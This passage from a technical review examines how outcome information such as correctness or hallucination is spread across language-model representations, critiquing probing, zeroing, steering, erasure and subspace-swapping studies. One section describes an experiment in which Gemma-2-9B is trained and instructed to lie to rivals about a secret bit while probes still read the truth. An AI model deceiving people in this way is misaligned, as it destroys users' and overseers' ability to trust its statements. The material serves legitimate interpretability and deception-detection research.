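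The reason GPT-2's full probe beats its best subspace is less clear. Weaker directions could hold information that the subspace lacks, or the penalised probe could be better at estimating a single direction. The difference of 0.04 is also no larger than the uncertainty Cho and colleagues report for the full probe's score. Repeating the sweep with more labels would help distinguish these possibilities.

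Cho and colleagues' results don't show that correctness needs more than one direction. The full linear probe, which computes a single weighted sum, reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Partial least squares can take several steps to construct one useful direction, as it does for the suppressor pair. Within the subspace, a simple rule also worked about as well as a trained classifier. The rule compares a case's distances from the average correct answer and the average incorrect one, so a flat plane separates its two predictions, and one weighted sum is enough to determine which side a case is on.

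Even without partial least squares, the difference between the two averages gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.91. Using the subspace raised the AUC by 0.057 on average. This gain could come from the extra directions or from correcting a single direction for correlated noise.

A nonlinear code also looks unlikely, at least within the subspace. Classifiers that allow curved boundaries came within 0.02 of the linear probe's AUC in nine models. Representing each class by two or three clusters instead of one average lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. These tests could still miss a structure like the ring, because partial least squares selects directions by their linear relationship with the label and could discard the ring's coordinates before they reach the nonlinear classifiers.

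### What fifty examples can establish

Armstrong and colleagues found their direction with far fewer labels. They scaled every hidden state to length 1, then subtracted the average state for a question's incorrect answers from the state for its correct answer. They averaged these differences over fifty questions to get the direction. Across the five models they tested, the best layer was 56% to 70% of the way through the model.

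The direction had an AUC of 0.693 on individual question–answer pairs, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer. This test is harder than choosing among answers to one question, because anything that the question adds to every option's score cancels out in a multiple-choice test but adds noise when the pairs are separate. Gemma-2-2B's 66.5% accuracy on four-option science questions would correspond to an AUC of about 0.83 within a question if the scores were normal with equal spread.

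A logistic probe trained on the same fifty examples came within 2.1 percentage points of the direction's accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the average captures all the discriminative information available from those examples. That is plausible, but the similar accuracy isn't evidence that the average captures all the information in the representation. Fifty examples are far too few to estimate how the noise in thousands of coordinates is correlated, so the logistic probe was unlikely to find better weights.

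Doubling the sample to 100 examples didn't help either. Accuracy stayed at 60.6% for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and fell from 67.8% to 65.6% for Gemma-2-2B. This suggests that the method had reached its limit. A method that also corrects for correlated noise could have a higher limit, as it does for the suppressor pair.

The number of labels mattered more in Cho and colleagues' experiment. For GPT-2, their rule based on two averages scored 0.69 with 25 labels and 0.76 with 100. They describe the first score as 90% of the full-data score. But guessing scores 0.5, so 25 labels gave only a little over 70% of the full-data improvement over chance.

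The number of directions can also depend on how many kinds of question a dataset contains. Armstrong and colleagues estimated separate directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions was below 0.15 in absolute value. A probe for all three tasks might therefore need several directions, even if each task needs only one.

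However, noise in the estimates makes the directions look more different than they are. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference on the science questions was 8.1 times as long as the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. Noise alone would give an average of fifty examples in 2,048 dimensions a length of √(2,048/50) = 6.4 on the same scale. The signal therefore accounts for (8.1² − 6.4²)/8.1², or about 0.38, of the squared length, so two independent estimates of the same direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.38, not 1. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the similarity would be about 0.62. Similarities below 0.15 still suggest different directions, but less strongly than they would if the estimates had no noise.

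### Whether the selected neurons are special

Gao and colleagues measured units in the intermediate computation inside each layer, so their neurons are not the coordinates that Xu and colleagues counted. They defined a unit's contribution as the length of the vector it adds to the layer's output, divided by the length of the whole output. This measure has no sign, so a unit whose contributions for true and false answers were equal in size but opposite in direction would look uninformative.

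The study that identified "H-Neurons" (hallucination-associated neurons) built its training data by sampling ten answers to each of many trivia questions. It kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that the model always answered incorrectly. The study then measured each unit's average contribution over the words that stated the answer, and fitted a logistic probe to these measurements. The probe had a penalty on absolute weights, which sets most weights to zero. The H-Neurons are the units with positive weights.

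The method selected about 35 of Gemma-3-4B's 348,160 units. A classifier using them detected false trivia answers with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random units. Across six models, classifiers using selected units were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate on trivia than those using random units. They were usually more accurate on other datasets too, but on questions about invented things, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier was 43.1% accurate, worse than both guessing and using random units.

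These experiments give one point on a best-k curve and one on a random-k curve, which is more than Xu and colleagues' pruning test provides. But Gao and colleagues don't compare the selected units with a probe on all units, so it's unknown what share of the available information those units contain. They also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected units suppressed, so the number of selected units isn't the smallest number that prediction requires.

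The random units' accuracy of 62.0% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.61, compared with 1.47 for the selected units, assuming equal class sizes and normally distributed scores. If the random units had independent noise, about 200 of them would match the 35 selected ones, which is still only 0.06% of the model's units. Shared noise could make the required number much larger, or prevent any number of random units from matching the selected ones.

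Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B with stricter labels. Their probes kept only four to nine units per dataset and had AUCs of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. They report better detection than the original paper on the first two datasets, but they compare the AUC's distance from 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random units. Their accuracy on trivia, averaged over the two classes, was 71.2%, lower than the original's 76.9% on a test set with equal classes. The basic finding therefore replicates, but these accuracies don't support the claimed improvement on trivia.

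Their further tests suggest that other units could replace many of the selected ones:

| Dataset | Selected units | Strongly correlated with an unselected unit | Also top-ranked with a squared-weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Web questions | 4 | 4 | 0 |

"Strongly correlated" here means a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value. A penalty on absolute weights tends to keep one unit from a group of similar ones, while a penalty on squared weights spreads the weight over the group, so redundancy would produce the different rankings. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and selected again, two selections typically shared about 60% to 80% of their units.

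A correlation of 0.7 doesn't make two units interchangeable, though. If the substitute is related to correctness only through the selected unit, its squared correlation with the label is about half the selected unit's. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen units have such a close partner. If most do, the high correlations are a general property of these layers and not specific to hallucination.

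### Measurements that would settle the question

None of the four papers draws full best-k and random-k curves with a new probe fitted at each size. For 1% of the coordinates, the competing explanations predict different results:

| Where the information is | Best 1% | Random 1% | The other 99%, with a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a few coordinates | Near the full score | Usually near chance | Near chance |
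| Repeated in many coordinates | Near the full score | Near the full score | Near the full score |
| Spread evenly, with independent noise | Far below the full score | Far below the full score | Near the full score |

Researchers could run this test on existing hidden states. They would need to rescale the coordinates first and get the full score from a penalised linear probe on the whole representation. Running the test both before the model answers and after a supplied answer would separate the effect of timing from the choice of what to count.

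The test also needs more cases than some of these experiments used. With 100 test problems (a fifth of MATH500), an AUC near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.05. With 2,000 problems split equally between successes and failures, it would be about 0.012.

For directions, the deciding test is still whether a flexible predictor does better with the whole representation than with the linear probe's score alone.

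The closest existing curves suggest that the information is redundant across neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues and the NeuroActiSep study both found that selected neurons had a clear advantage only in small sets, and the correlated units reported by Cavus and colleagues are also consistent with redundancy. But all three studied units inside the layers and false factual answers. No one has yet tested whether a few residual-stream coordinates hold most of the information about a maths answer before the model writes it.

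## Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can read an outcome from a representation even if no later part of the network uses that information. Suppose the next layer computes a single weighted sum, uᵀh, of the representation h. Changing h by Δ changes the sum by uᵀΔ. A probe's AUC depends on the distance between the class averages and the noise around them, not on u. If u gives zero weight to the informative coordinate in representation A, a probe on that coordinate still has an AUC of 0.921, but deleting the coordinate does not change the network's output.

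A model's representation could easily contain information about success that the model doesn't use. A hard problem changes many of the numbers a model computes while working on it, and those changes predict failure whether or not the model uses any estimate of its own chances. Information can also be left over from earlier training, as Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues note in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023).

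To find out what a network uses, researchers edit the representation while the network runs and measure how the output changes. There are four common edits:

| Intervention | Edit | What a changed output shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Set chosen coordinates to 0 | Later layers need something in those coordinates | The coordinates hold more than the outcome |
| Steering | Add a multiple of one direction | Later layers respond to that direction | The network may never move along it unaided |
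| Erasure | Remove a subspace so that probes fail | Later layers need something in that subspace | The subspace may hold other information too |
| Swapping | Replace one input's part of a subspace with another's | The difference between the inputs in that subspace can change the output | The edit can produce a state that never occurs naturally |

An unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the network may still use the information. In representation D, deleting the clean coordinate leaves 99 noisy copies, which still give an AUC of 0.912. The deletion would hardly change the output of a network that uses all the copies.

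### Zeroing "value neurons"

Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a 7-billion-parameter model that others had trained further on maths by reinforcement learning. In one layer at a time, they zeroed the 1% of coordinates that ranked highest in their pruned probe (about 36 of 3,584) and measured accuracy on MATH500. The unedited model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
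|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Wanda is a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. The most useful comparison is the next-token column, for which Xu and colleagues trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token, then zeroed the 1% of coordinates with the largest weights in that probe. Accuracy didn't fall, so ranking coordinates by probe weight doesn't always select ones the model needs.

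The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but zeroing a coordinate removes everything in it along with the outcome information. Suppose a coordinate averages 50 with a standard deviation of 1, and successes raise it by 0.2. Setting it to zero moves it by about 50 standard deviations, far outside the range that later layers receive. This would damage the model's output even if successes did not change the coordinate at all.

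Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and warn that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have very large activations. Random sets of coordinates are a poor check for this overlap, because if a layer had five coordinates with very large activations, a random 1% of the layer would miss all five about 95% of the time.

They also zeroed several kinds of unusual coordinate directly, but only in layer 2. Zeroing "massive activations", a few extremely large values, made no difference (76.0% accuracy). Zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate measures of similarity between representations, lowered accuracy to 65.8%. Zeroing the value neurons lowered it much further, to 37.0%, but the paper doesn't give the number of coordinates in each set. It also doesn't include this test for layers 3 and 5, where zeroing the value neurons lowered accuracy the most. In layer 3, zeroing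 the coordinates Wanda selected lowered accuracy by 27 points, so that layer has coordinates that matter to the model for reasons unrelated to reward.

A matched control would settle the question. For each value neuron, the researcher would choose another coordinate in the same layer with a similar average size and spread but a low weight in the probe, and then zero the matched set. If accuracy fell as far as it did when the value neurons were zeroed, the size of the activations would explain the result. If the value neurons with the largest activations have no match, the researcher could leave them out and test the rest. Setting each value neuron to its average instead of zero would also help, because this removes all its outcome information but keeps its activation in the normal range.

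Xu and colleagues also mention that a probe trained on different responses might select different coordinates. They compared the selections for the base model and two versions trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over layers 2 to 4. Any two of the three top-1% sets shared 38% to 45% of their coordinates, compared with about 1% by chance. This substantial overlap doesn't rule out the activation-size explanation, because related models are likely to have their largest activations in the same coordinates.

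### What factual recall adds

If zeroing simply broke the model, it should affect every task. Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2:

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition maths | 75.2 | 37.0 | 49% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 93.0 | 52.8 | 57% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2 | 66.2 | 81% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 | 89% |
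| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 | 108% |

Factual recall barely changed, so the model wasn't completely broken. Xu and colleagues suggest that the value neurons may therefore be specific to reward. But factual answers are also right or wrong, so value applies to them too. The results fit better with coordinates that support reasoning, or long answers, than with ones that estimate success in general.

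Answer length could produce the same pattern. Suppose the edit gives each generated token a 0.2% chance of derailing the answer. A 400-token solution would survive 45% of the time, and a five-token factual answer 99% of the time. Benchmarks that require longer answers would then lose more accuracy, which plausibly fits the order in the table. Layer 2 also had the smallest loss on MATH500 of the four layers, so factual recall might not survive the same edit in layer 5. Testing recall in layer 5, and testing reasoning questions with one-word answers, would separate these explanations.

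In another experiment, on the 14-billion-parameter model, zeroing the top 20% of value neurons shifted the peaks and troughs of a "dopamine neuron" in layer 5, while zeroing a random 20% left them mostly in place. This result adds little evidence, since an edit that disrupts a model's reasoning would probably disrupt any later coordinate that tracks it.

### Steering along the correctness direction

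Cho and colleagues tested a direction instead of a set of coordinates. They scaled their probe's weights to length 1 and added a multiple of them to the representation at every token while the model wrote its own answers:

h′ = h + αŵ

Without steering, Qwen2-7B had an error rate of 56% on 617 held-out TruthfulQA questions. Steering along the probe's direction raised it to 61% at α = −5 and lowered it to 52% at α = +5, a difference of 9.1 percentage points, or about 56 questions. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the probe's direction changed it by 0.3 points, both with the opposite sign.

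The 9.1-point effect in the paper's abstract is for Qwen2-7B alone, though the abstract can be read as giving that figure for all six models. Across the six, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. If the two results compared for each model came from separate sets of 617 questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.8 points, so the weakest effect could be noise. Using the same questions for both results makes the comparison more precise, by an amount that depends on how many individual answers changed.

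Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they normally use the outcome information along it. In the suppressor pair, for example, the best probe computes h₁ − 0.8h₂. If the next layer depends only on h₂, which has no outcome information of its own, steering along the probe's direction with α = 5 still changes h₂ by −3.1. The output therefore changes even though the network wasn't using the outcome information.

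Random directions are a weak control here too. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any particular direction that later layers use, so steering along it will usually have very little effect. Steering along a probe direction for an unrelated label would be a harder test.

The direction that predicts best may also have less influence than one that predicts badly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a secret bit and had them tell the truth about it to an ally but lie to a rival. Jayabahu trained one probe for the bit only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, and another on conversations with both. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to lie, the probe trained on both ranked the rival conversations perfectly by the true bit in the last layer, while the ally-only probe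 ranked them almost exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0.015.

Jayabahu then steered the model along each direction in layer 32 of 42 and counted truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. Steering along the direction from ally conversations alone moved the truthful share between 16% and 93%. Steering along the direction from both kinds of conversation moved it between 37% and 52%. The direction from both kinds was the better probe, so a researcher who used probe performance to identify the direction the model uses would have chosen the one with less effect on its answers.

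A large steering effect can have more than one explanation. Adding the same vector to every input may simply bias the model towards one answer. In a version of the game where Qwen2.5-14B had to infer the bit, its unsteered answers to rivals were truthful about 61% of the time when the bit was 1 and 15% when it was 0. Steering one way changed these shares to 69% and 11%, and steering the other way to 53% and 19%. Jayabahu concludes that such a test can't distinguish a general answer bias from use of the true bit. TruthfulQA answers are free text, so a bias towards one symbol can't explain the result for Qwen2-7B. But steering that made the model more cautious might reduce its errors even if the direction carried no information about whether a particular answer is right.

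### Why erasure cannot count directions

Cho and colleagues also erased the correctness information using RLACE, a method that looks for the direction whose removal hurts linear probes most. In five models, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detection. But the AUC only measures what a probe can read after the edit, so it doesn't show whether the model answers differently.

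Erasure also gives no information about how many directions the outcome occupies. A binary label has only two class averages, so there is only one difference between them, δ. The 2023 method LEACE removes it with

h′ = h − δ · wᵀ(h − μ) / (wᵀδ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ

and μ is the average over all cases. The new class averages differ by δ − δ(wᵀδ)/(wᵀδ) = 0. Every weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has the same average for successes and failures, which gives every linear probe a d′ of 0. The edit removes one direction, however many directions or coordinates hold information about the outcome.

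In the two-requirements example, a case succeeds only if h₁ and h₂ are both positive. The class averages differ only along h₁ + h₂, so removing that direction reduces the AUC of linear probes to 0.5. But h₁ − h₂ remains, and cases where it is close to zero are more likely to succeed, so a nonlinear probe that uses |h₁ − h₂| still has an AUC of 0.72. Cho and colleagues accept that erasure can't distinguish a mechanism with one dimension from one with eight.

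Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) can lead to the opposite error, overcounting dimensions. It trains a probe, removes the probe's weight direction, trains another on what is left, and repeats until probes can no longer predict the outcome. The weights usually don't point along δ, because they also correct for correlated noise and are estimated from limited data, so part of the difference between the classes survives each round. If the weights had a cosine of 0.5 with the remaining difference every time, each round would leave 87% of that difference's length. Shrinking it to a tenth would take 16 rounds, which would suggest 16 dimensions when one was enough.

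### When the probe fails but the network doesn't

A probe can fail even when the information is still present. Rozanova and colleagues tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each example in their dataset replaces a noun phrase in a sentence with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. The right answer depends only on the relation between the two phrases and on whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation, so removing both features should make the task impossible.

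They applied INLP to the final representation, just before the model's classifier. For a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the results were:

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| Effect of the surrounding sentence | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
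| Both together | 64.5 | 20.5 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| The right answer itself | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

In the last row, a probe could identify the right answer only 40.6% of the time after erasure, yet the model's own classifier was 78.2% accurate on the same edited representation. The information must still have been there in a form that the probes missed, which is possible because the classifier includes a nonlinear step. One of the other models lost 16.5 points when INLP removed the right answer, so the method doesn't always fail.

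Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removes too few directions from such a large representation. They also found that removing the same small number of random directions consistently had no effect, so a comparison with random removal can't show that a feature is unused. Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that the probes found. If the model can still do the task, those directions are enough for it. They report that this separates models better than erasure does, and that its results are closer to what would be expected from the dataset's design.

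### What counts as chance after erasure

Before interpreting unchanged behaviour, a researcher has to check that the erasure worked. Jayabahu did this for Gemma-2-9B after using reinforcement learning to train it to lie to rivals. After each removal, Jayabahu trained a new probe on 420 of 600 examples and measured its AUC on the other 180. The reported score is the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC.

Noise alone raises this score above 0.5. To measure by how much, Jayabahu shuffled the labels 20 times, trained a new probe each time, and used the 95th percentile of the scores as a threshold. In layer 32, this threshold was between 0.576 and 0.581.

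Sampling noise is enough to explain a threshold of that size. With 90 test cases in each class and no information, an AUC has a standard deviation of

√((90 + 90 + 1) / (12 × 90 × 90)) = 0.043

and 95% of AUCs fall within 1.96 × 0.043 = 0.085 of 0.5. The expected threshold is therefore about 0.585. It depends on the size of the test set, so researchers should recalculate it for each experiment and not reuse 0.58. Twenty shuffles also give only a rough estimate of a 95th percentile.

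These are the scores after INLP removed different numbers of directions, fitted on 4,000 examples:

| Directions removed | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Shuffled threshold, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 | 0.581 |

Removing one fitted direction did not change the score, and no removal brought it below the shuffled threshold. The model also kept telling allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. Jayabahu draws no conclusion about whether the model uses the bit, because the score never fell below the threshold. Without that check, the continued truth-telling would have looked like evidence that the model doesn't use the bit.

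In layer 32, the scores after removing two or more directions are close to the threshold, so little of the bit remained linearly readable there. Even a score below the threshold would not have shown that the bit was unavailable to later layers. The system prompt states the bit, so those layers could still read it from earlier positions, which an edit at the final position doesn't change.

The amount of data used for erasure also matters. When INLP had fewer examples than the representation's 3,584 dimensions, removing two directions from layer 32 left a score of 0.727 instead of 0.600. A researcher could mistake that gap for evidence of information in additional directions.

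The AUCs of 0.48 to 0.51 after erasure in Cho and colleagues' experiment look like chance. Noise alone would produce AUCs between about 0.47 and 0.53, even if all 817 of TruthfulQA's answer pairs had been used for testing.

### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the only one of these methods that varies the number of directions and measures an effect for each number. It takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base's component in a subspace with the source's:

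h′ = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The k columns of R are orthogonal unit vectors, so RRᵀ keeps only the part of h_source − h_base that lies in the subspace they span. If h_base = (3, 1), h_source = (−2, 5) and the subspace is the first axis, the swap changes h_base to (−2, 1). DAS trains R so that swapping this part between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. It then repeats the training for different values of k.

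Cho and colleagues ran this on TruthfulQA with nine values of k from 1 to 32:

| Model | Best k | AUC at best k | AUC at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

The results suggest that a few directions are enough to carry the causal effect in these models, but a peak at k = 3 doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that at most five dimensions carry it. As with the partial least squares curves, the drop of 0.9 to 3.4 points by k = 32 probably comes from fitting more directions to the same data. The peak could also overstate the number needed if one direction does almost as well as three. If the information is redundant, a different subspace might work equally well.

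A successful swap can also create an effect the network doesn't normally have. Suppose h₁ carries the outcome, h₂ is always 0, and the next layer uses only h₂. The base is (0, 0) and the source is (2, 0). Swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the next layer doesn't use h₁ and h₂ is the same in both inputs. But swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 1), which changes h₂ from 0 to 1. DAS could find this diagonal because it trains R to produce an effect. Testing the direction's parts separately, as with the two coordinates here, would reveal the problem.

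Cho and colleagues define the causal subspace as the dimensions where the swap flips predicted correctness. They fed the models finished answers, and a language model doesn't normally give a verdict on an answer it has just read. A flipped prediction is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses the information than a change in what it writes. Their steering experiment measured the model's own answers, but steered along only one direction. Swapping subspaces of different sizes while the model writes, then counting how many answers become right or wrong, would test how many directions the model uses.

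## What the spread implies for interpretability

Researchers who trace outcome information to a few coordinates tend to name them. Xu and colleagues write of value neurons and dopamine neurons, after cells in the brain's reward system, and others write of truth neurons and hallucination neurons. The reasoning behind such names is roughly this:

1. A few coordinates are enough to predict the outcome.
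2. People can inspect a few coordinates.
3. Inspection reveals what those coordinates mean.
4. So an outcome encoded in few coordinates is interpretable.

It is easy to assume the converse too, that nobody can interpret an outcome spread over thousands of coordinates. Neither claim holds in general.

### From few coordinates to a readable rule

Coordinates that are enough to predict an outcome may not be the only ones that carry information about it. In representation D, for example, later layers might use the 99 noisy copies and not the clean coordinate. Someone who inspected only the clean coordinate could then understand a good predictor of the outcome without learning anything about how the network uses that information.

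Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect outcome information to occupy few coordinates. Under the superposition hypothesis, features that are frequent and important in training get dedicated representations, and an estimate of success is useful throughout reasoning. But a dedicated representation can be a direction that no other feature overlaps, as it is for the outcome in both A and B. Such a direction lines up with a coordinate only if something favours the coordinate system.

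How easily people can understand a probe that uses few coordinates depends on how it combines them. One per cent of the hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B is 41 coordinates, but the value probe feeds them into 1,024 hidden units, so its first layer still has 41,984 weights after pruning. This arguably makes it harder to understand than a linear probe on the whole hidden state, which computes a single weighted sum with 4,096 weights. A linear probe fitted to the 41 coordinates would be simpler, and could replace the pruned probe if it predicted as well.

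### What it takes to name a coordinate

Premise 3 is the weakest. A coordinate may predict success just because it correlates with something else that predicts success, such as difficulty, length or topic. Suppose difficulty correlates at 0.5 with failure, and a coordinate correlates at 0.8 with difficulty and has no other link to the outcome. The coordinate's correlation with failure is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With equal numbers of successes and failures, that gives an AUC of about 0.73, which is higher than the average of 0.67 for value neurons.

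A search for coordinates that predict a model's success could easily return ones that track problem difficulty instead. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the same pre-answer states to predict both how hard school competition problems are for people and how often the model solves them. The linear probes predicted human difficulty better than the model's success rate.

In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the value neurons that Xu and colleagues selected on two maths datasets and one science dataset overlapped more than chance would predict. This overlap doesn't establish that the neurons encode value, because a neuron that tracks difficulty could also be selected on all three datasets.

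A more careful way to name a coordinate has four steps. They work equally well for a direction, which also gives one number per case.

1. Look at the cases with the highest and lowest values, plus some from the middle, and guess what the number tracks.
2. Remove the effect of known correlates, such as difficulty, length, topic and the model's confidence, and check that the number still predicts the outcome.
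3. Use the name to predict the number on new cases. Include some that separate the guess from its rivals, such as long easy problems and short hard ones.
4. Change the number inside the network, and check that the behaviour in the name changes while other behaviour stays the same.

The name "dopamine neuron" for coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of one model rests mainly on step 1. Xu and colleagues plotted the coordinate's value over individual solutions and saw it peak when the model found a key step and dip when the model made a logical error. Plots like these are useful for forming guesses, but the coordinate might also respond to any paragraph that states a result. The paper also reports correlations with changes in the chance of success, but these are for probes on many coordinates, so they don't test this coordinate alone.

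David (2025), in *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, adds statistical tests to step 1. The data are survey responses from 2,058 people. David summarised each person's responses as 384 numbers, then reduced these to 64 with a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. Dimension 33 stood out for its variance and range. People with high values on it gave about 63 more extreme answers ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree") than people with low values, and about 73 fewer neutral ones. Both differences had p-values below 0.001, and David interprets the dimension as opinion strength and decisiveness.

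The reported effect size, a d′ above 0.8, probably overstates the relationship across all users, because comparing only the extremes exaggerates the difference. If the two groups were the top and bottom tenths, a correlation of only about 0.22 across all users, explaining 5% of the variance, would be enough to produce a d′ of 0.8.

Even so, the name may be right. David denies that dimension 33 is intrinsically privileged or unique. Training leaves the axes free to rotate, so an equally good model might split opinion strength over several dimensions. The tests support the claim that one direction in this model tracks opinion strength, but they don't show that the model has a special unit for it.

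A direction can pass step 2 and fail step 3. Cho and colleagues checked whether their correctness direction for TruthfulQA was detecting answer length. A probe using only length had an AUC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers lowered the full probe's performance by just 1.3%, so length can't explain the result. But when they applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers, the AUCs were between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher, so the representation did contain information about correctness. An AUC of 0.18 means the TruthfulQA direction usually ranked an incorrect answer above a correct one.

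"Correctness" is too broad a name for such a direction. Training on several datasets and testing on a held-out one gave average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, so the name is more defensible for those directions. The same procedure left GPT-2's AUC at 0.50.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied a version of step 3 to hundreds of candidates. They started with sparse-autoencoder latents that were more active on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average d′ for each group of 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04, high enough to count them as reasoning features by the usual standard.

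They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words or phrases into the web text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, if small effects with a d′ as low as 0.2 are included. In the main results, 23% to 66% of the candidates had a d′ of at least 0.8.

For 248 of the latents that passed, another language model guessed what each one responded to and wrote counterexamples. Some counterexamples activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and others paraphrased reasoning but didn't activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

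The test is hard to calibrate because no latent has passed it. Running it on latents whose meaning is undisputed would show how often it rejects a correct name. The definition is also demanding, because a latent for one kind of reasoning, such as checking a calculation, would not respond to reasoning in general. Ma and colleagues point out that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case no single latent would pass.

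### One readable number from thousands of coordinates

The converse claim is false for representation B. None of its coordinates has an AUC above 0.556, so there is little point in naming them individually. But their sum, a single number per case, has an AUC of 0.921. A researcher can rank cases by that sum, track it through a solution and apply the same four steps to it. In the raw hidden state, the difference between the averages for correct and incorrect answers gives a score of this kind.

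Spreading the information across many dimensions makes a score's errors harder to explain. When a score with 4,096 small weights is wrong about a case, no single coordinate accounts for the error. If the score used a few named coordinates instead, a researcher could see that, for example, the one for length was unusually high.

Several directions are harder to interpret than one. Partial least squares finds a subspace by its covariance with the label, and Cho and colleagues warn that the axes inside such a subspace are arbitrary up to rotation. In the two-requirements example, where h₁ is correctness and h₂ is speed, the first component is proportional to h₁ + h₂ and the second to h₁ − h₂, so each mixes the two requirements. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers the requirements, but a probe on both components predicts equally well before and after the rotation, so its accuracy can't show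 which axes match them.

Cho and colleagues therefore do not name their components. They found two to eight directions, and an earlier study reported three confidence mechanisms. They treat the similarity in number as a coincidence, not as evidence that the components correspond to those mechanisms.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better axes, with one concept to each latent. If f holds the latents for a representation h, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from them, training in the common version minimises

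‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where the second term penalises activity and λ sets its strength. The penalty pushes the network to describe each input with few active latents. In B, such a network could in principle give the outcome direction its own latent and so turn a distributed encoding into a concentrated one. But training doesn't use outcome labels, so nothing rewards it for doing this.

Ma and colleagues show how the penalty can instead favour superficial cues. When the learned directions are at right angles and have length 1, the penalty moves every latent closer to zero by λ/2 and sets any latent smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero. Suppose a piece of reasoning adds 1 along the direction for the word "wait" and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two parts have equal length, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. With λ = 0.4, the latent for "wait" shrinks to 0.8, and the other 100 become zero.

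This depends on their assumption that the other part differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. If success always shifts the representation along the same direction, as in B, the network could learn that direction and keep it. The calculation therefore gives reason to doubt latents named after varied behaviour such as reasoning, but it doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder must miss an outcome.

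*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures how well sparse autoencoders isolate known concepts in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It uses generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). Most latents responded to only one concept, which was not true of the models' original coordinates. But each concept was split over several latents, and a sparse probe generally kept improving until it used about ten.

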